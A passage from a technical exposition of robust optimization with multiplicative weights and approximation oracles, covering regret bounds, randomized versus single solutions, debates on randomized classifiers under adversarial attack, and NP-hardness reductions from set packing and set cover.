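On the other hand, $\Phi_T$ is at least as large as any one of its terms, so $\ln \Phi_T \ge \eta \sum_t L_i(x_t)$ for every objective $i$. Combining the two inequalities and dividing by $\eta T$ gives

$$R \;\le\; \frac{\ln m}{\eta T} + \frac{\eta}{8}.$$

If the step size is too small, the term $\ln m/(\eta T)$ is large, because the weights take many rounds to shift to the worst objective. If it is too large, the weights change too much in response to single rounds, which the term $\eta/8$ accounts for. The derivation assumes only that the losses lie between 0 and 1, so they may depend on the current weights. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on this, since the oracle receives $w_t$ before it returns $x_t$.

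At the paper's step size, $\ln m/(\eta T)$ equals $\sqrt{2 \ln m/T}$, and $\eta/8$ adds another sixteenth of that amount. The derivation therefore gives a regret bound 17/16 times the paper's. The paper's bound is slightly too small for this step size. For example, if $m = 2$ and every solution that the oracle returns has losses of (1, 0), the adversary's total regret over 50 rounds is 8.38, but the paper's bound is 8.33.

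The error is harmless, because increasing the step size by 8% restores the stated constant. The derived bound is smallest at $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln m/T}$, four times the paper's step size. This gives $R \le \sqrt{\ln m/(2T)}$, half the bound stated in the paper.

### How many calls it takes

The slack is the term that Theorem 1 adds to ατ. With four objectives and 50 rounds, it is $\sqrt{2 \ln 4/50} \approx 0.24$, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. For a slack of 0.01, the theorem requires about 27,700 calls, which is impractical for most purposes if each call means training a neural network from scratch. With the larger step size, the slack is 0.12 after 50 rounds, and reaching 0.01 takes about 6,900 calls. With either step size, halving the slack takes four times as many calls.

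Adding objectives increases the number of calls slowly by comparison, because the number depends on $m$ only through its logarithm. For a slack of 0.01, a million objectives require about 276,000 calls, ten times as many as four objectives do. Each round also takes more computation, since the adversary uses the new solution's loss on every objective.

More calls reduce the slack in the theorem's bound, but they don't make up for a poor oracle. If α = 1.2 and τ = 0.3, then ατ exceeds τ by 0.06 however long the algorithm runs. With four objectives, reducing the slack from 0.01 to 0.001 would take about 2.8 million calls instead of 27,700. In this case, it would make more sense to use a better solver.

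Far fewer calls are enough when τ is small. For step sizes up to 1, Chen, Lucier and colleagues also prove that

$$\max_i \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[L_i(x)] \;\le\; \alpha(1+\eta)\tau + \frac{\ln m}{\eta T}.$$

(The main text of the paper has $2 \ln m$ in the last term, but the proof in the appendix gives $\ln m$.) The proof replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality $e^z \le 1 + z + z^2$, which holds for $z \le 1$. The term that accounts for overreacting in a round is then $\eta$ times the weighted average of the *squared* losses. The losses are between 0 and 1, so squaring them never makes them larger, and this term is at most $\eta$ times the weighted average loss. The sum over all rounds is at most $\eta V$, which is small if the oracle's solutions have small losses.

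For example, when $m = 4$, α = 1 and τ = 0.01, Theorem 1 requires about 693,000 calls to bring the worst expected loss down to 0.012, while the bound for small losses requires about 13,900 with η = 0.1. If some solution has no loss on any objective, then τ = 0, and setting η = 1 brings the worst expected loss down to 0.01 after 139 calls, instead of the 27,700 that Theorem 1 requires. In this case, reaching a loss of ε takes $\ln(m)/\varepsilon$ calls. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler get the same rate, also by assuming that the learner can get nearly everything right.

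With the best step size, the slack in this bound is $2\sqrt{\alpha\tau \ln m/T}$. That is less than the slack in Theorem 1 whenever ατ is below 1/2, and less than the smallest slack that Hoeffding's lemma gives when ατ is below 1/8. But finding the best step size requires a rough estimate of τ, which the user may not have.

For rewards, the adversary makes each weight proportional to $e^{-\eta \times \text{total reward}}$, so that objectives with low rewards gain weight. With the greedy algorithm as the oracle for choosing $k$ elements, the worst expected reward is at least

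$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big)(1-\eta)\,\tau - \frac{\ln m}{\eta T},$$

where τ is now the best worst-case reward of any set of $k$ elements. If τ = 0.5, there are ten reward functions and the algorithm makes 200 calls with η = 0.19, the guarantee is about 0.195. Even unlimited calls could only raise it to 0.316, because of the greedy algorithm's own limit.

### Infinitely many objectives

It is impossible to keep a running total for each objective if there are infinitely many. In an appendix, Chen, Lucier and colleagues treat families of losses $L(x, w)$, where $w$ is an unknown parameter from a convex set $W$. They assume that the loss is concave in $w$ and 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving $w$ changes the loss by at most the distance moved. The oracle takes a value of $w$ and returns a solution within a factor α of the best for that value.

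The adversary now learns by projected gradient steps. After each round it computes the direction in which a change of $w$ would most increase the loss of the latest solution, and adds this gradient to a running sum. The next $w$ is the point of $W$ closest to η times the sum. Concavity ensures that the gradients never understate what another $w$ would have gained. The slack is

$$\max_{w \in W} \|w\| \, \sqrt{\frac{2}{T}},$$

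so the size of the parameter set replaces the number of objectives.

The finite problem is the special case where $W$ is the set of all weightings of $m$ objectives. The gradient is then the vector of $m$ losses. Its Euclidean norm can be as large as $\sqrt{m}$, so the losses must be divided by $\sqrt{m}$ to meet the Lipschitz condition. After this correction, the slack is $\sqrt{2m/T}$ for gradient steps, compared with $\sqrt{2\ln m/T}$ for multiplicative weights. With 1,000 objectives, gradient steps would need about 145 times as many calls for the same guarantee.

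Concavity in $w$ is also a serious restriction. Suppose $w$ is a digit's angle of rotation. A classifier trained mostly on upright digits tends to have low loss near zero degrees and higher loss on both sides, which is the opposite of concave. A simple alternative is to treat each angle on a fine grid as a separate objective. Steps of a tenth of a degree between −30 and 30 degrees give 601 objectives, for which Theorem 1 requires about 128,000 calls for a slack of 0.01, less than five times as many as for four objectives. The guarantee then covers the angles on the grid, and the angles in between if the loss changes little from one grid point to the next.

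### Why the adversary learns and the solver responds

In Algorithm 1, the adversary needs a careful learning rule because it has to commit to its weights first. The learner sees the weights before choosing, so it only needs to call the oracle.

If the learner had to move first, playing the best response to the adversary's past choices would not be enough. Suppose the learner does this in the three-solution game, starting with $a$. The adversary picks objective 2. The best response to that choice is $b$, so the learner plays $b$ and the adversary picks objective 1. Now $a$ and $b$ have the same total loss, and whichever the learner plays next, the adversary picks the objective on which that solution fails. The learner loses 1 in every round, although it would have lost only 0.5 per round on average by always playing $a$ or always playing $b$.

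The learner could avoid this by using multiplicative weights over the solutions. The number of rounds would grow only with the logarithm of the number of solutions, but the learner would have to store and update a weight for each solution. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 radio mast sites out of 100, and a neural network has far more possible parameter settings.

An oracle helps with this problem but doesn't solve it. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, study a learner with $N$ options and an oracle that finds the best option for any mixture of the adversary's moves in a single time step. Their algorithm brings average regret below ε in a total time of about $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on $\sqrt{N}$ in general. For the 17 trillion sets of masts, $\sqrt{N}$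 is about 4 million, but for $N = 2^{100}$ it is about $10^{15}$.

Hazan and Koren's lower bound relies on a problem in which the oracle doesn't help the learner. The $N$ options are split into $\sqrt{N}$ blocks of $\sqrt{N}$ options, with one good option hidden at random in each block. The adversary plays the good options in order, one per round. An option has loss 0 against the adversary's move if it is good and does not come before that move in the order, and loss 1 otherwise. When the learner asks for the best option against the moves so far, the oracle can correctly return the latest move, which the learner already knows and which has loss 1 in the next round. To do better, the learner has to find a good option before the adversary reveals it, and Hazan and Koren show that this requires inspecting at least $\sqrt{N}/4$ options on average.

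A continuous version of the result applies to non-convex losses on a $d$-dimensional cube. Even if the losses change only gradually from point to point and the learner has an exact optimization oracle, the time to reach low regret can grow exponentially with $d$. For convex losses of this kind, some regret bounds do not depend on the dimension. Algorithm 1 therefore has the greatest advantage on non-convex problems, because the adversary learns over $m$ objectives and the learner sees the weights before choosing a solution, so it never has to achieve low regret without them.

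Hazan and Koren also prove a lower bound of about $\sqrt{N}$ on the running time for approximately solving games in which both players have $N$ options and an oracle for their best responses. Theorem 1 is consistent with this bound because Algorithm 1 reads all $m$ losses in every round, so its running time would also exceed $\sqrt{N}$ if there were as many objectives as solutions. The algorithm is fast because there are usually few objectives.

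A stronger oracle can avoid the limit. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) uses a "smooth" oracle, which adds a random number to each option's total score before choosing the best. The noise stops the adversary from predicting the learner's choice, and the running time no longer depends on $N$. However, the oracle has to optimize a sum that includes random noise for every possible solution, and an ordinary training program, which accepts a weighted dataset, has no obvious way to do that.

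### Earlier versions of the argument

In the early 1950s, George Brown proposed "fictitious play", in which each player repeatedly plays the best response to the opponent's past moves. Arora and colleagues describe multiplicative weights as a soft version of this idea, because it favours options that have done well without putting all the weight on the best one. Researchers in several fields discovered such rules independently. In machine learning, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth used one to combine the predictions of several experts, and Freund and Schapire extended it to general losses in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting* (1996). Their algorithm, Hedge, uses the same exponential update as Algorithm 1.

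Freund and Schapire developed the application to games further in *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999), which Feige and colleagues built on. In their survey, Arora and colleagues credit Freund and Schapire with the method of solving a zero-sum game in which one player uses multiplicative weights and the other calls an exact best-response oracle. The survey's version needs $4 \ln n/\varepsilon^2$ calls for an error of ε, where $n$ is the number of options the learning player has. For the related problem of finding a point in a convex set that satisfies many constraints, the survey also allows the oracle a small additive error. Theorem 1 differs mainly in the multiplicative factor α, which takes only one line of the proof to handle.

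### Reversing the roles

It can also make sense for the learner to learn and the adversary to call the oracle. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) lets the adversary choose any distribution within a given optimal transport cost of the observed sample, which is the lowest cost of turning the sample into that distribution by moving probability from point to point. The adversary has infinitely many options, and if it learned by gradient steps, it would have to bring each result back into the permitted set, which is often intractable.

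Computing the worst distribution for a *fixed* decision is much easier under these assumptions. The problem reduces to dividing the transport budget among the observed data points, and some worst distribution has at most one more point than the sample. So in each round the adversary responds to the current decision with a nearly worst distribution, and the decision maker then updates the decision with an online learning algorithm, such as projected subgradient steps.

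After $T$ rounds, the method averages the decisions and the distributions. The worst-case loss of the average decision exceeds the best possible loss against the average distribution by at most

$$\frac{\mathcal{R}_T}{T} + \delta,$$

where $\mathcal{R}_T$ is the decision maker's total regret and δ is the additive error of the adversary's oracle. The proof is a mirror image of the one for Theorem 1, with the regret now on the decision maker's side and the oracle's error on the adversary's. Under suitable conditions, subgradient steps have a total regret proportional to $\sqrt{T}$, so reaching a gap of ζ takes a number of rounds proportional to $1/\zeta^2$, as in Algorithm 1.

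This arrangement requires a convex set of decisions and a loss that is convex in the decision. Convexity lets the decision maker learn efficiently and lets the method return the average decision as a single answer. The decision set in the three-solution example is not convex, because it has no point halfway between $a$ and $b$, and the loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters. For such problems, Algorithm 1 needs only the oracle, but it returns a distribution over solutions rather than a single one.

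## What a randomized solution does and does not guarantee

Algorithm 1 returns a distribution $P$ over solutions. For a distribution, "the loss in the worst case" can mean three different things:

- The *worst expected loss*, $\max_i \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[L_i(x)]$, is the largest of the $m$ expected losses.
- The *expected worst loss*, $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\max_i L_i(x)]$, is the average of the solutions' worst-case losses.
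- The *worst-case loss of the draw*, $\max_i L_i(\hat{x})$, belongs to the one solution $\hat{x}$ that comes out of the draw, so it depends on luck.

They can be far apart, as the digit classifiers and the three-solution example show:

| Randomized solution | Worst expected loss | Expected worst loss | Worst-case loss of the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, B or C, equally likely | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.65 or 0.70 |
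| Classifier E with certainty | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Solution a or b, equally likely | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

Theorem 1 bounds only the worst expected loss. Its proof compares the adversary's weights with the best *single* objective for the whole run. The expected worst loss is the expected loss when an adversary can choose a new objective for each recorded solution, and low regret does not bound it.

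Every solution has a worst-case loss of at least τ, so a mixture's expected worst loss is also at least τ. Its worst expected loss can be below τ, but only if some of its solutions have a loss above that expected value on some objective. The expected worst loss is at most $m$ times the worst expected loss, because the largest of $m$ non-negative losses is at most their sum.

### The randomized optimum

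The randomized optimum τ\* is the smallest worst-case expected loss that any distribution over solutions achieves. By the argument above, it is at least $\tau/m$. For the digit classifiers, τ\* equals τ, so E alone is as good as any mixture. Every classifier has an average loss of at least 0.30 when the losses are weighted 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so every mixture of them does too.

Theorem 1 also holds with τ\* in place of τ. Chen, Lucier and colleagues prove this in Theorem 11 by treating each distribution over solutions as a single solution. The original oracle is still α-approximate for this enlarged problem, whose deterministic optimum is τ\*, so Theorem 1 applies. The result is a distribution over distributions, but drawing a distribution and then a solution from it is equivalent to drawing from one distribution over solutions.

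A finished run also gives bounds on τ\*. The worst expected loss of the output is an upper bound. If $V$ is again the average weighted loss during the run, $V/\alpha$ is a lower bound, because every solution the oracle returns has a weighted loss of at most ατ\*. Since τ is at least τ\*, $V/\alpha$ is also a lower bound on τ. If a recorded solution has a worst-case loss close to $V/\alpha$, that loss is also close to the best single solution's, and there is no need to randomize. This check requires α, which is rarely known for neural networks.

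### The cost of a single draw

*Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning* (Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) studies classifiers that must do well on $k$ data distributions at once. It gives an example in which a randomized classifier has low expected error on every distribution, although each classifier it can draw fails completely on one of them. There are $k$ inputs, all with the correct label 1, and distribution $i$ consists of input $i$ alone. Classifier $h_i$ is wrong on input $i$ and right on the others. A classifier drawn uniformly from $h_1, \dots, h_k$ has an expected error of $1/k$ on each distribution, which is 1% when $k = 100$. But each $h_i$ is always wrong on distribution $i$, so any classifier drawn has a worst-case error of 100%.

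Larsen and colleagues also bound how bad a draw can be. Let $v$ be the worst expected error. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative random number can greatly exceed its mean: the probability that it reaches $a$ times the mean is at most $1/a$. So for each distribution, the probability that the drawn classifier's error reaches $2kv$ is at most $1/(2k)$. By the union bound, the probability that this happens for at least one of the $k$ distributions is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is 1/2. Hence

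$$\max_i L_i(\hat{x}) \le 2kv \quad \text{with probability at least } \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With four distributions and $v = 0.05$, the drawn classifier has at least a 50% chance of having an error of at most 0.40 on all of them. With four distributions and $v$ above 1/8, the bound is useless because it exceeds 1. Larsen and colleagues call the bound too conservative for practical use, but it cannot be improved much in general, because in their example every draw has a worst-case error of exactly $kv$, where $k$ is the number of distributions.

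In that example τ is 1, so no single solution does well, but a draw from the mixture can do badly even when one does. Suppose we add a solution with a loss of $1/k$ on every objective, which lowers τ to $1/k$. For any weights, the $h_i$ with the smallest weight has a weighted loss of at most $1/k$, so an exact oracle may keep returning the $h_i$ and never the new solution. The mixture then still satisfies Theorem 1, but every solution in it has a worst-case loss $k$ times as large as τ.

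### When the expected loss is the right measure

The guarantee applies if the objective does not depend on the draw. For example, suppose an engineer draws a classifier separately for each of 1,000 sites, and each site has one fixed distortion that the engineer doesn't know. The average error over the sites will probably be at most slightly above the worst expected loss, but some sites will get a classifier that is bad for their distortion.

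The guarantee also applies if a classifier is drawn afresh from $P$ for every query. The distortion may then change from one image to the next, and whoever chooses it may know $P$ and all earlier draws, but not the current one. Over 10,000 images, with a classifier drawn for each after its distortion is chosen, the error rate exceeds the worst expected error by more than 0.012 with probability at most 5%. However, this requires storing every classifier in the mixture, and the same image may get different labels on different occasions.

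If the engineer draws one classifier and uses it permanently, the guarantee provides little information about that classifier's performance. If a single site encounters all the distortions, the relevant loss is the classifier's worst-case loss. An adversary who sees which classifier was drawn before choosing the distortion can cause this loss deliberately. Even if the engineer draws a new classifier for each query, the expected loss against such an adversary is the expected worst-case loss, which is never below τ.

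Making a fresh random draw for each answer also has a weakness if an attacker needs only one mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* that if each answer to some input is correct with probability $p$, then $N$ independent answers are all correct with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.95$ and 50 attempts, this probability is under 8%.

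### The dispute over randomized classifiers

Researchers disagree about whether randomizing helps against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an input that make a classifier err. Both sides of the main theoretical dispute assume that the attacker knows the probability of each classifier being used but not which one is drawn, and they score the randomized classifier by its expected error. Unlike the adversary in the 2017 game, this attacker chooses a change for each input separately.

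*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) supports randomizing in two-class problems where the attacker incurs a penalty for each input changed. The penalty is either a constant λ between 0 and 1 or depends on the size of the change. The paper proves that no fixed classifier and fixed attack are best responses to each other. It also proves that every fixed classifier loses to some mixture of two classifiers. The mixture uses the original classifier with probability $q$ and otherwise the best response to the optimal attack on the original, where $q$ must be below 1 but above both λ and 1 − λ.

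To see why this works, take λ = 0.2 and $q = 0.9$. Against the original classifier alone, the attacker gains 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from each correctly classified input close enough to the decision boundary to be pushed across it. Against the mixture, the same change fools only the original classifier, so the gain is at most 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. Some inputs further from the boundary become vulnerable to attacks on the second classifier, but these attacks succeed with probability 0.1, which is less than the penalty of 0.2, so the attacker does not change those inputs.

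This argument depends on the attacker's penalty. As λ approaches zero, $q$ must approach 1, so the probability of using the second classifier approaches zero. In *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) considered attackers who face no penalty and reached the opposite conclusion for two classes. They proved that for any randomized classifier, some fixed classifier has at least as low an expected error under attack.

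Their fixed classifier applies a threshold $s$ between 0 and 1. It answers 1 exactly when $h(x) > s$, where $h(x)$ is the probability that the randomized classifier gives input $x$ the label 1. If $s$ is uniformly random, each input gets the label 1 with probability $h(x)$, just as with the randomized classifier. For an input whose correct label is 0, the attacker's best choice at every threshold is the altered version with the highest $h$. For an input whose correct label is 1, it is the version with the lowest $h$. The attacker therefore gains nothing from learning $s$. So the average error of the threshold classifiers under attack is no higher than that of the randomized classifier, and at least one threshold does as well as the average.

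An equally weighted mixture of $M$ classifiers gives only $M$ distinct rules to try, each of which answers 1 if the number of votes for 1 reaches a different threshold. In Larsen and colleagues' example with three or more inputs, a simple majority vote is right on every input.

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also showed when randomizing helps even without a penalty on the attacker. The vote may not belong to the original class of classifiers. If only that class is available, a mixture can have a lower error under attack than any of its members when different changes fool different classifiers. The improvement depends on the gap between two probabilities for each input: the probability that the attacker can fool the drawn classifier when the draw is known, and the highest probability of fooling it with a single change chosen without knowing the draw. The mixture's error under attack equals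 its members' average error under attack minus the expected gap. In one of their examples, no linear classifier has an error under attack below 1/3, but a coin toss between two of them achieves 1/4.

The two theorems don't contradict each other, since only one of them assumes that the attacker incurs a penalty for attacking. The experimental evidence for randomizing is weaker. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Pinot and colleagues reported that their mixture of classifiers was 55% accurate under a strong attack, compared with 42% for a single classifier trained on attacked images. But according to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues, later work found that the existing methods for training such mixtures, including this one, were inadequate.

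The two-class theorem also fails for three or more classes. For example, suppose three equally likely images come from three different classes, and each pair shares an altered version, but no altered version is common to all three. A fixed classifier gives each shared version one label, so at most one of the three images can be safe from attack, and the error is at least 2/3. Choosing between the two possible labels with equal probability at each shared version reduces the error to 1/2. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, constructed several data distributions on which randomizing significantly lowers the best achievable error, and identified three structural conditions necessary for it to help. Pinot is also a coauthor, so members of both earlier teams now agree that the number of classes matters.

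The theorem on thresholds is of limited use for the digit problem because there are ten classes and because the theorem compares errors under attacks chosen separately for each image. Those errors can be much higher than the worst expected error. For example, if each image is misread under exactly one of four distortions and the failures are spread evenly across the distortions, the error is 25% under any one distortion but 100% when an attacker can choose a distortion for each image.

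### Keeping fewer solutions

A mixture of thousands of neural networks would be too unwieldy to use. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, reduce the number by solving a linear program, which minimizes a linear function subject to linear constraints. For the worst-case problem, it gives each recorded solution $x_t$ a new probability $p_t$:

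$$\min_{p,\,v} \; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t L_i(x_t) \le v \;\text{ for every } i, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t = 1, \qquad p_t \ge 0.$$

The program needs only the $mT$ losses that Algorithm 1 has already recorded. The old mixture's equal probabilities satisfy the constraints, so the new mixture's worst expected loss is no higher.

Some optimum lies at a corner of the feasible region, where at most $m$ solutions have positive probability. The program has $T + 1$ variables, including $v$, so at least $T + 1$ constraints must hold with equality at a corner. At most $m$ of these are loss constraints, and one is the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. The remaining $T - m$ or more must be of the form $p_t = 0$, so at most $m$ probabilities are positive. Cotter and colleagues state a bound of $m + 1$ when their procedure is applied to worst-case problems, because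 they fix $v$ in advance, which removes a variable. In general, the bound of $m$ cannot be lowered, since the mixture in Larsen and colleagues' example needs all $k$ classifiers to achieve $1/k$.

With four distortions and 50 recorded networks, a randomized solution needs at most four of the networks. Cotter and colleagues also tested their procedure on census data, using it to predict whether a person's income exceeded $50,000, subject to four fairness constraints. In one version, the program kept three of 100 models, and the test error fell from 16.3% to 15.5%. On the corrupted digits from the 2017 paper, it kept only one network, though the theory does not guarantee this.

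Shrinking a mixture doesn't derandomize it, because the program minimizes the worst expected loss regardless of how each remaining solution does on its own. It can even drop the best single solution. If the recorded solutions are $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the three-solution example, the program gives $a$ and $b$ a probability of 1/2 each and drops $c$, the only one with a worst-case loss below 1.

Someone who needs a single solution can instead keep the recorded solution with the lowest worst-case loss. This is at least as good as a random draw, and its worst-case loss is at most $m$ times the mixture's worst expected loss, but Larsen and colleagues' example shows that it can be that bad. Chen, Lucier and colleagues tested this on networks where the task was to choose a few nodes from which as many others as possible could be reached, whichever of several random versions of the network turned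 out to be real. In two experiments on a network of votes among Wikipedia users, the best recorded set's worst-case reward was on average 99.5% and 85.5% of the mixture's worst expected reward. On an artificial network of 100 nodes, it was only 50.9%. In another experiment on an artificial network of that size, they could check every possible set, and the best recorded one achieved on average 73% of the highest worst-case reward, so there were better single solutions that the algorithm had not returned.

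## Why finding one good solution can be computationally hard

In the last of those experiments, Chen, Lucier and colleagues could find the best single set by checking all 4,950 pairs of nodes. With more nodes and larger sets, there are soon too many candidates to check. They proved that access to the oracle does not, in general, make a good single solution easy to find, unless P = NP. For some problems, a fast algorithm can minimize every weighted average exactly, but finding one solution with a worst-case loss close to the deterministic optimum τ is NP-hard.

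### Losses and set packing

The usual way to prove a problem NP-hard is by a reduction, which shows that a fast algorithm for it would also solve another problem already known to be NP-hard. Theorem 9 in the 2017 paper uses a reduction from set packing, the problem of deciding whether a collection of sets contains $k$ sets, no two of which share an element.

Let $m$ be the number of elements. Set packing is NP-hard even if $m$ is greater than $4k$, because adding elements that belong to no set does not change the answer. The new problem has one objective for each element, and a solution is a choice of $k$ items. The losses are linear, which means that each item adds a fixed amount to each loss. There are two kinds of items:

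- Each set in the collection has one *set item*. It adds $2/m$ to the loss of every element in the set and $1/(km)$ to the loss of every other element.
- Each element has $k$ *decoys*. A decoy adds $1/k$ to the loss of its own element and nothing to the other losses.

An exact oracle for this problem can always return the $k$ decoys of the element whose objective has the smallest weight. That weight is at most $1/m$, so each of these decoys adds at most $1/(km)$ to the weighted average, while a set item adds at least $1/(km)$ for any weights. If the oracle does this, its answers don't depend on the sets, so no number of calls can help to find a packing.

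For example, take $k = 2$, the elements 1 to 9 and the sets {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {3,4}. (The elements 7, 8 and 9 are there only to make $m$ greater than 8.) There are 18 decoys and three set items, which makes 210 possible pairs:

| Solution | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| Both decoys of one element | 1 |
| One decoy and one set item | 5/9 or 13/18 |
| Decoys of two different elements | 1/2 |
| Overlapping sets, such as {1,2,3} and {3,4} | 4/9 |
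| Disjoint sets {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} | 5/18 |

The disjoint pair is the best single solution, so τ = 5/18, but Algorithm 1 never returns that pair with the oracle described above. Each call returns both decoys of one element, which raises the weight of that element's objective, so the next call returns another element's decoys. After nine calls, the algorithm has returned each element's decoys once. A uniform draw from these nine solutions has an expected loss of 1/9 on every objective. No distribution does better, because with equal weights every pair of items has an average loss of at least 1/9. But each of the nine solutions has a worst-case loss of 1, much as in the example with $k$ inputs above, so choosing the best of them does not reduce the worst-case loss.

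In general, if $k$ disjoint sets exist, their items have a worst-case loss of at most

$$\frac{2}{m} + \frac{k-1}{km} < \frac{3}{m}.$$

If no packing exists, every solution has a worst-case loss of at least $4/m$. Either it includes a decoy, which alone adds $1/k > 4/m$ to one loss, or two of its sets share an element, whose loss is then at least $2/m + 2/m$. A fast algorithm that always found a solution with worst-case loss within $1/m$ of τ would therefore solve set packing, because that loss would be below $4/m$ exactly when a packing exists.

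The printed theorem has a margin of $k/m$ instead of $1/m$, and this proof does not establish that version. In the example, $\tau + k/m$ is 1/2. Both the overlapping sets and two decoys of different elements meet that bound, so finding a solution within the printed margin does not necessarily show whether a packing exists.

Even the margin of $1/m$ is small in absolute terms. It is easy to pick one decoy from each of $k$ different elements, which gives a worst-case loss of $1/k$. For $k = 100$, the loss is 0.01, which would be good enough for most purposes.

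A different reduction gives a much larger margin. It needs no decoys, because a weighted average of linear losses is linear, so an exact oracle can minimize it by choosing the $k$ items that add least to it. The items are the nodes of a network, each link is an objective, and each chosen node adds 1/2 to the loss of every link it belongs to. If there are $k$ nodes with no links between them, choosing them gives a worst-case loss of at most 1/2. Otherwise, every choice of $k$ nodes includes both ends of some link and has a worst-case loss of 1. Deciding whether such a set of $k$ nodes exists is the independent set problem, which is NP-hard, so it is also NP-hard to guarantee a single solution within 0.49 of τ, or within a factor of 1.99. The printed margin of $k/m$ is below 1/2 whenever there are more than $2k$ objectives, so Theorem 9 is true as stated, although its proof doesn't establish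 that margin.

For losses, the reduction by Chen, Lucier and colleagues excludes factors up to 4/3, and the one with links excludes factors below 2. Neither excludes a method that always finds a solution with a worst-case loss of at most 2τ. Chen, Lucier and colleagues therefore overstate what they prove for losses when they introduce the theorem by saying that any non-trivial guarantee for a single solution is computationally infeasible in general.

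### Rewards and set cover

For rewards, the result is much stronger. Theorem 10 uses a reduction from set cover, which asks whether some $k$ of the given sets together contain every element. Each element again has its own objective, now to be maximized. A set item adds $1/(km)$ to the reward of each element in its set and nothing to the others, while a decoy adds $1/k$ to the reward of its own element. These rewards are linear, and therefore also monotone and submodular. An exact oracle can return the $k$ decoys of the element with the *largest* weight.

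With the same three sets, $k = 2$ and only the elements 1 to 6, the sets {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} cover all six elements and give a reward of 1/12 on each objective. Every other pair of items has a reward of zero on at least one objective. Each of the oracle's solutions has a reward of 1 on one objective and zero on the rest. A uniform mixture of these solutions has an expected reward of 1/6 on every objective.

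An approximation guarantee with factor α requires a worst-case reward of at least τ/α, which is positive whenever τ is, however large α is. In the example, an algorithm guaranteed to achieve just one millionth of the optimum would still have to find the one pair of sets that covers everything. A fast algorithm with any finite factor, even one that grows with the size of the problem, would therefore solve set cover.

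The problem remains hard even if somewhat larger solutions are allowed. For some positive constant $c$, it is NP-hard to distinguish collections that have a cover of $k$ sets from those that have no cover of $ck \log m$ sets. Suppose an algorithm may choose up to $ck \log m$ items, and its choice has a positive reward on every objective. Replacing each chosen decoy with any set that contains the decoy's element gives a cover of at most $ck \log m$ sets. So the algorithm can succeed only if such a cover exists. Since it must succeed whenever there is a cover of $k$ sets, it would distinguish the two cases.

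(The formula in the theorem also subtracts $1/(\alpha km)$ from the required reward. That makes the requirement zero when τ = $1/(km)$, as in the example, so that any choice of items would satisfy it. The proof supports the version without the subtraction.)

Krause, McMahan and colleagues had proved a closely related result ten years earlier, in *Selecting Observations against Adversarial Objectives* (2007). They wanted to place a limited number of sensors so that the measurements would be useful for whichever of several purposes an adversary chose. They first showed that the greedy algorithm can fail badly if it is applied directly to the smallest reward. For example, suppose the earlier rewards $f_1$ and $f_2$, which require the elements $a$ and $b$ respectively, are extended with two more elements, each adding 0.001 to any reward whose required element is missing. If only two elements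 are allowed, the greedy algorithm takes the two new ones and gets 0.002, although $a$ and $b$ together would give 1.

They then proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm limited to $k$ elements can guarantee any positive fraction of the best worst-case reward for monotone submodular functions. This holds even if the fraction is allowed to shrink exponentially with the size of the problem. By Theorem 10, the problem is hard even when the rewards are linear, the oracle is exact, and the algorithm may choose somewhat more than $k$ elements.

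How many more elements are enough? Krause and colleagues answered this with an algorithm called SATURATE. It caps every reward at a target level and averages the capped rewards, which gives another monotone submodular function. The greedy algorithm then adds elements until the average reaches the cap, which happens only when every objective has reached it. A binary search finds the highest level that is possible with the permitted number of elements. For rewards that are whole numbers, SATURATE does at least as well as the best set of $k$ elements if it may use

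$$k\,\Big(1 + \ln \max_s \sum_i F_i(\{s\})\Big)$$

elements, where $F_i(\{s\})$ is the reward of element $s$ alone on objective $i$. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can match the optimum with a number of elements smaller than this by any fixed percentage, unless all problems in NP have algorithms that are only slightly slower than polynomial.

The two papers' results are consistent on the instances in Theorem 10. After multiplying the rewards by $km$ to make them whole numbers, the largest total reward for a single item is $m$, so SATURATE needs at most $1 + \ln m$ times as many items, or about eight times as many with 1,000 objectives. A number of items proportional to $k \log m$ is therefore enough to match the optimum if the constant is large enough, but not enough for any guarantee if the constant is too small.

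### Classification and discrepancy

Theorem 9 requires the single solution to belong to the original solution space. In classification, an engineer can avoid this restriction by combining several classifiers into a new one outside the original class. Larsen and colleagues proved that finding one good classifier is still hard even with this freedom when the loss is the share of wrong labels. Their result applies to every fixed classifier that can be evaluated quickly.

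The simplest example has three inputs and two labels, plus and minus. For each of the three pairs of inputs, there are two data distributions. Both draw the two inputs with equal probability, but the correct label is always plus in the first and always minus in the second. A classifier that flips a coin for its label is wrong half the time on all six distributions. A fixed classifier has to give at least two of the three inputs the same label, so it is always wrong on the distribution that draws those two inputs and has the opposite label. Every fixed classifier therefore has a worst-case error of 100%, while τ\* is 50%.

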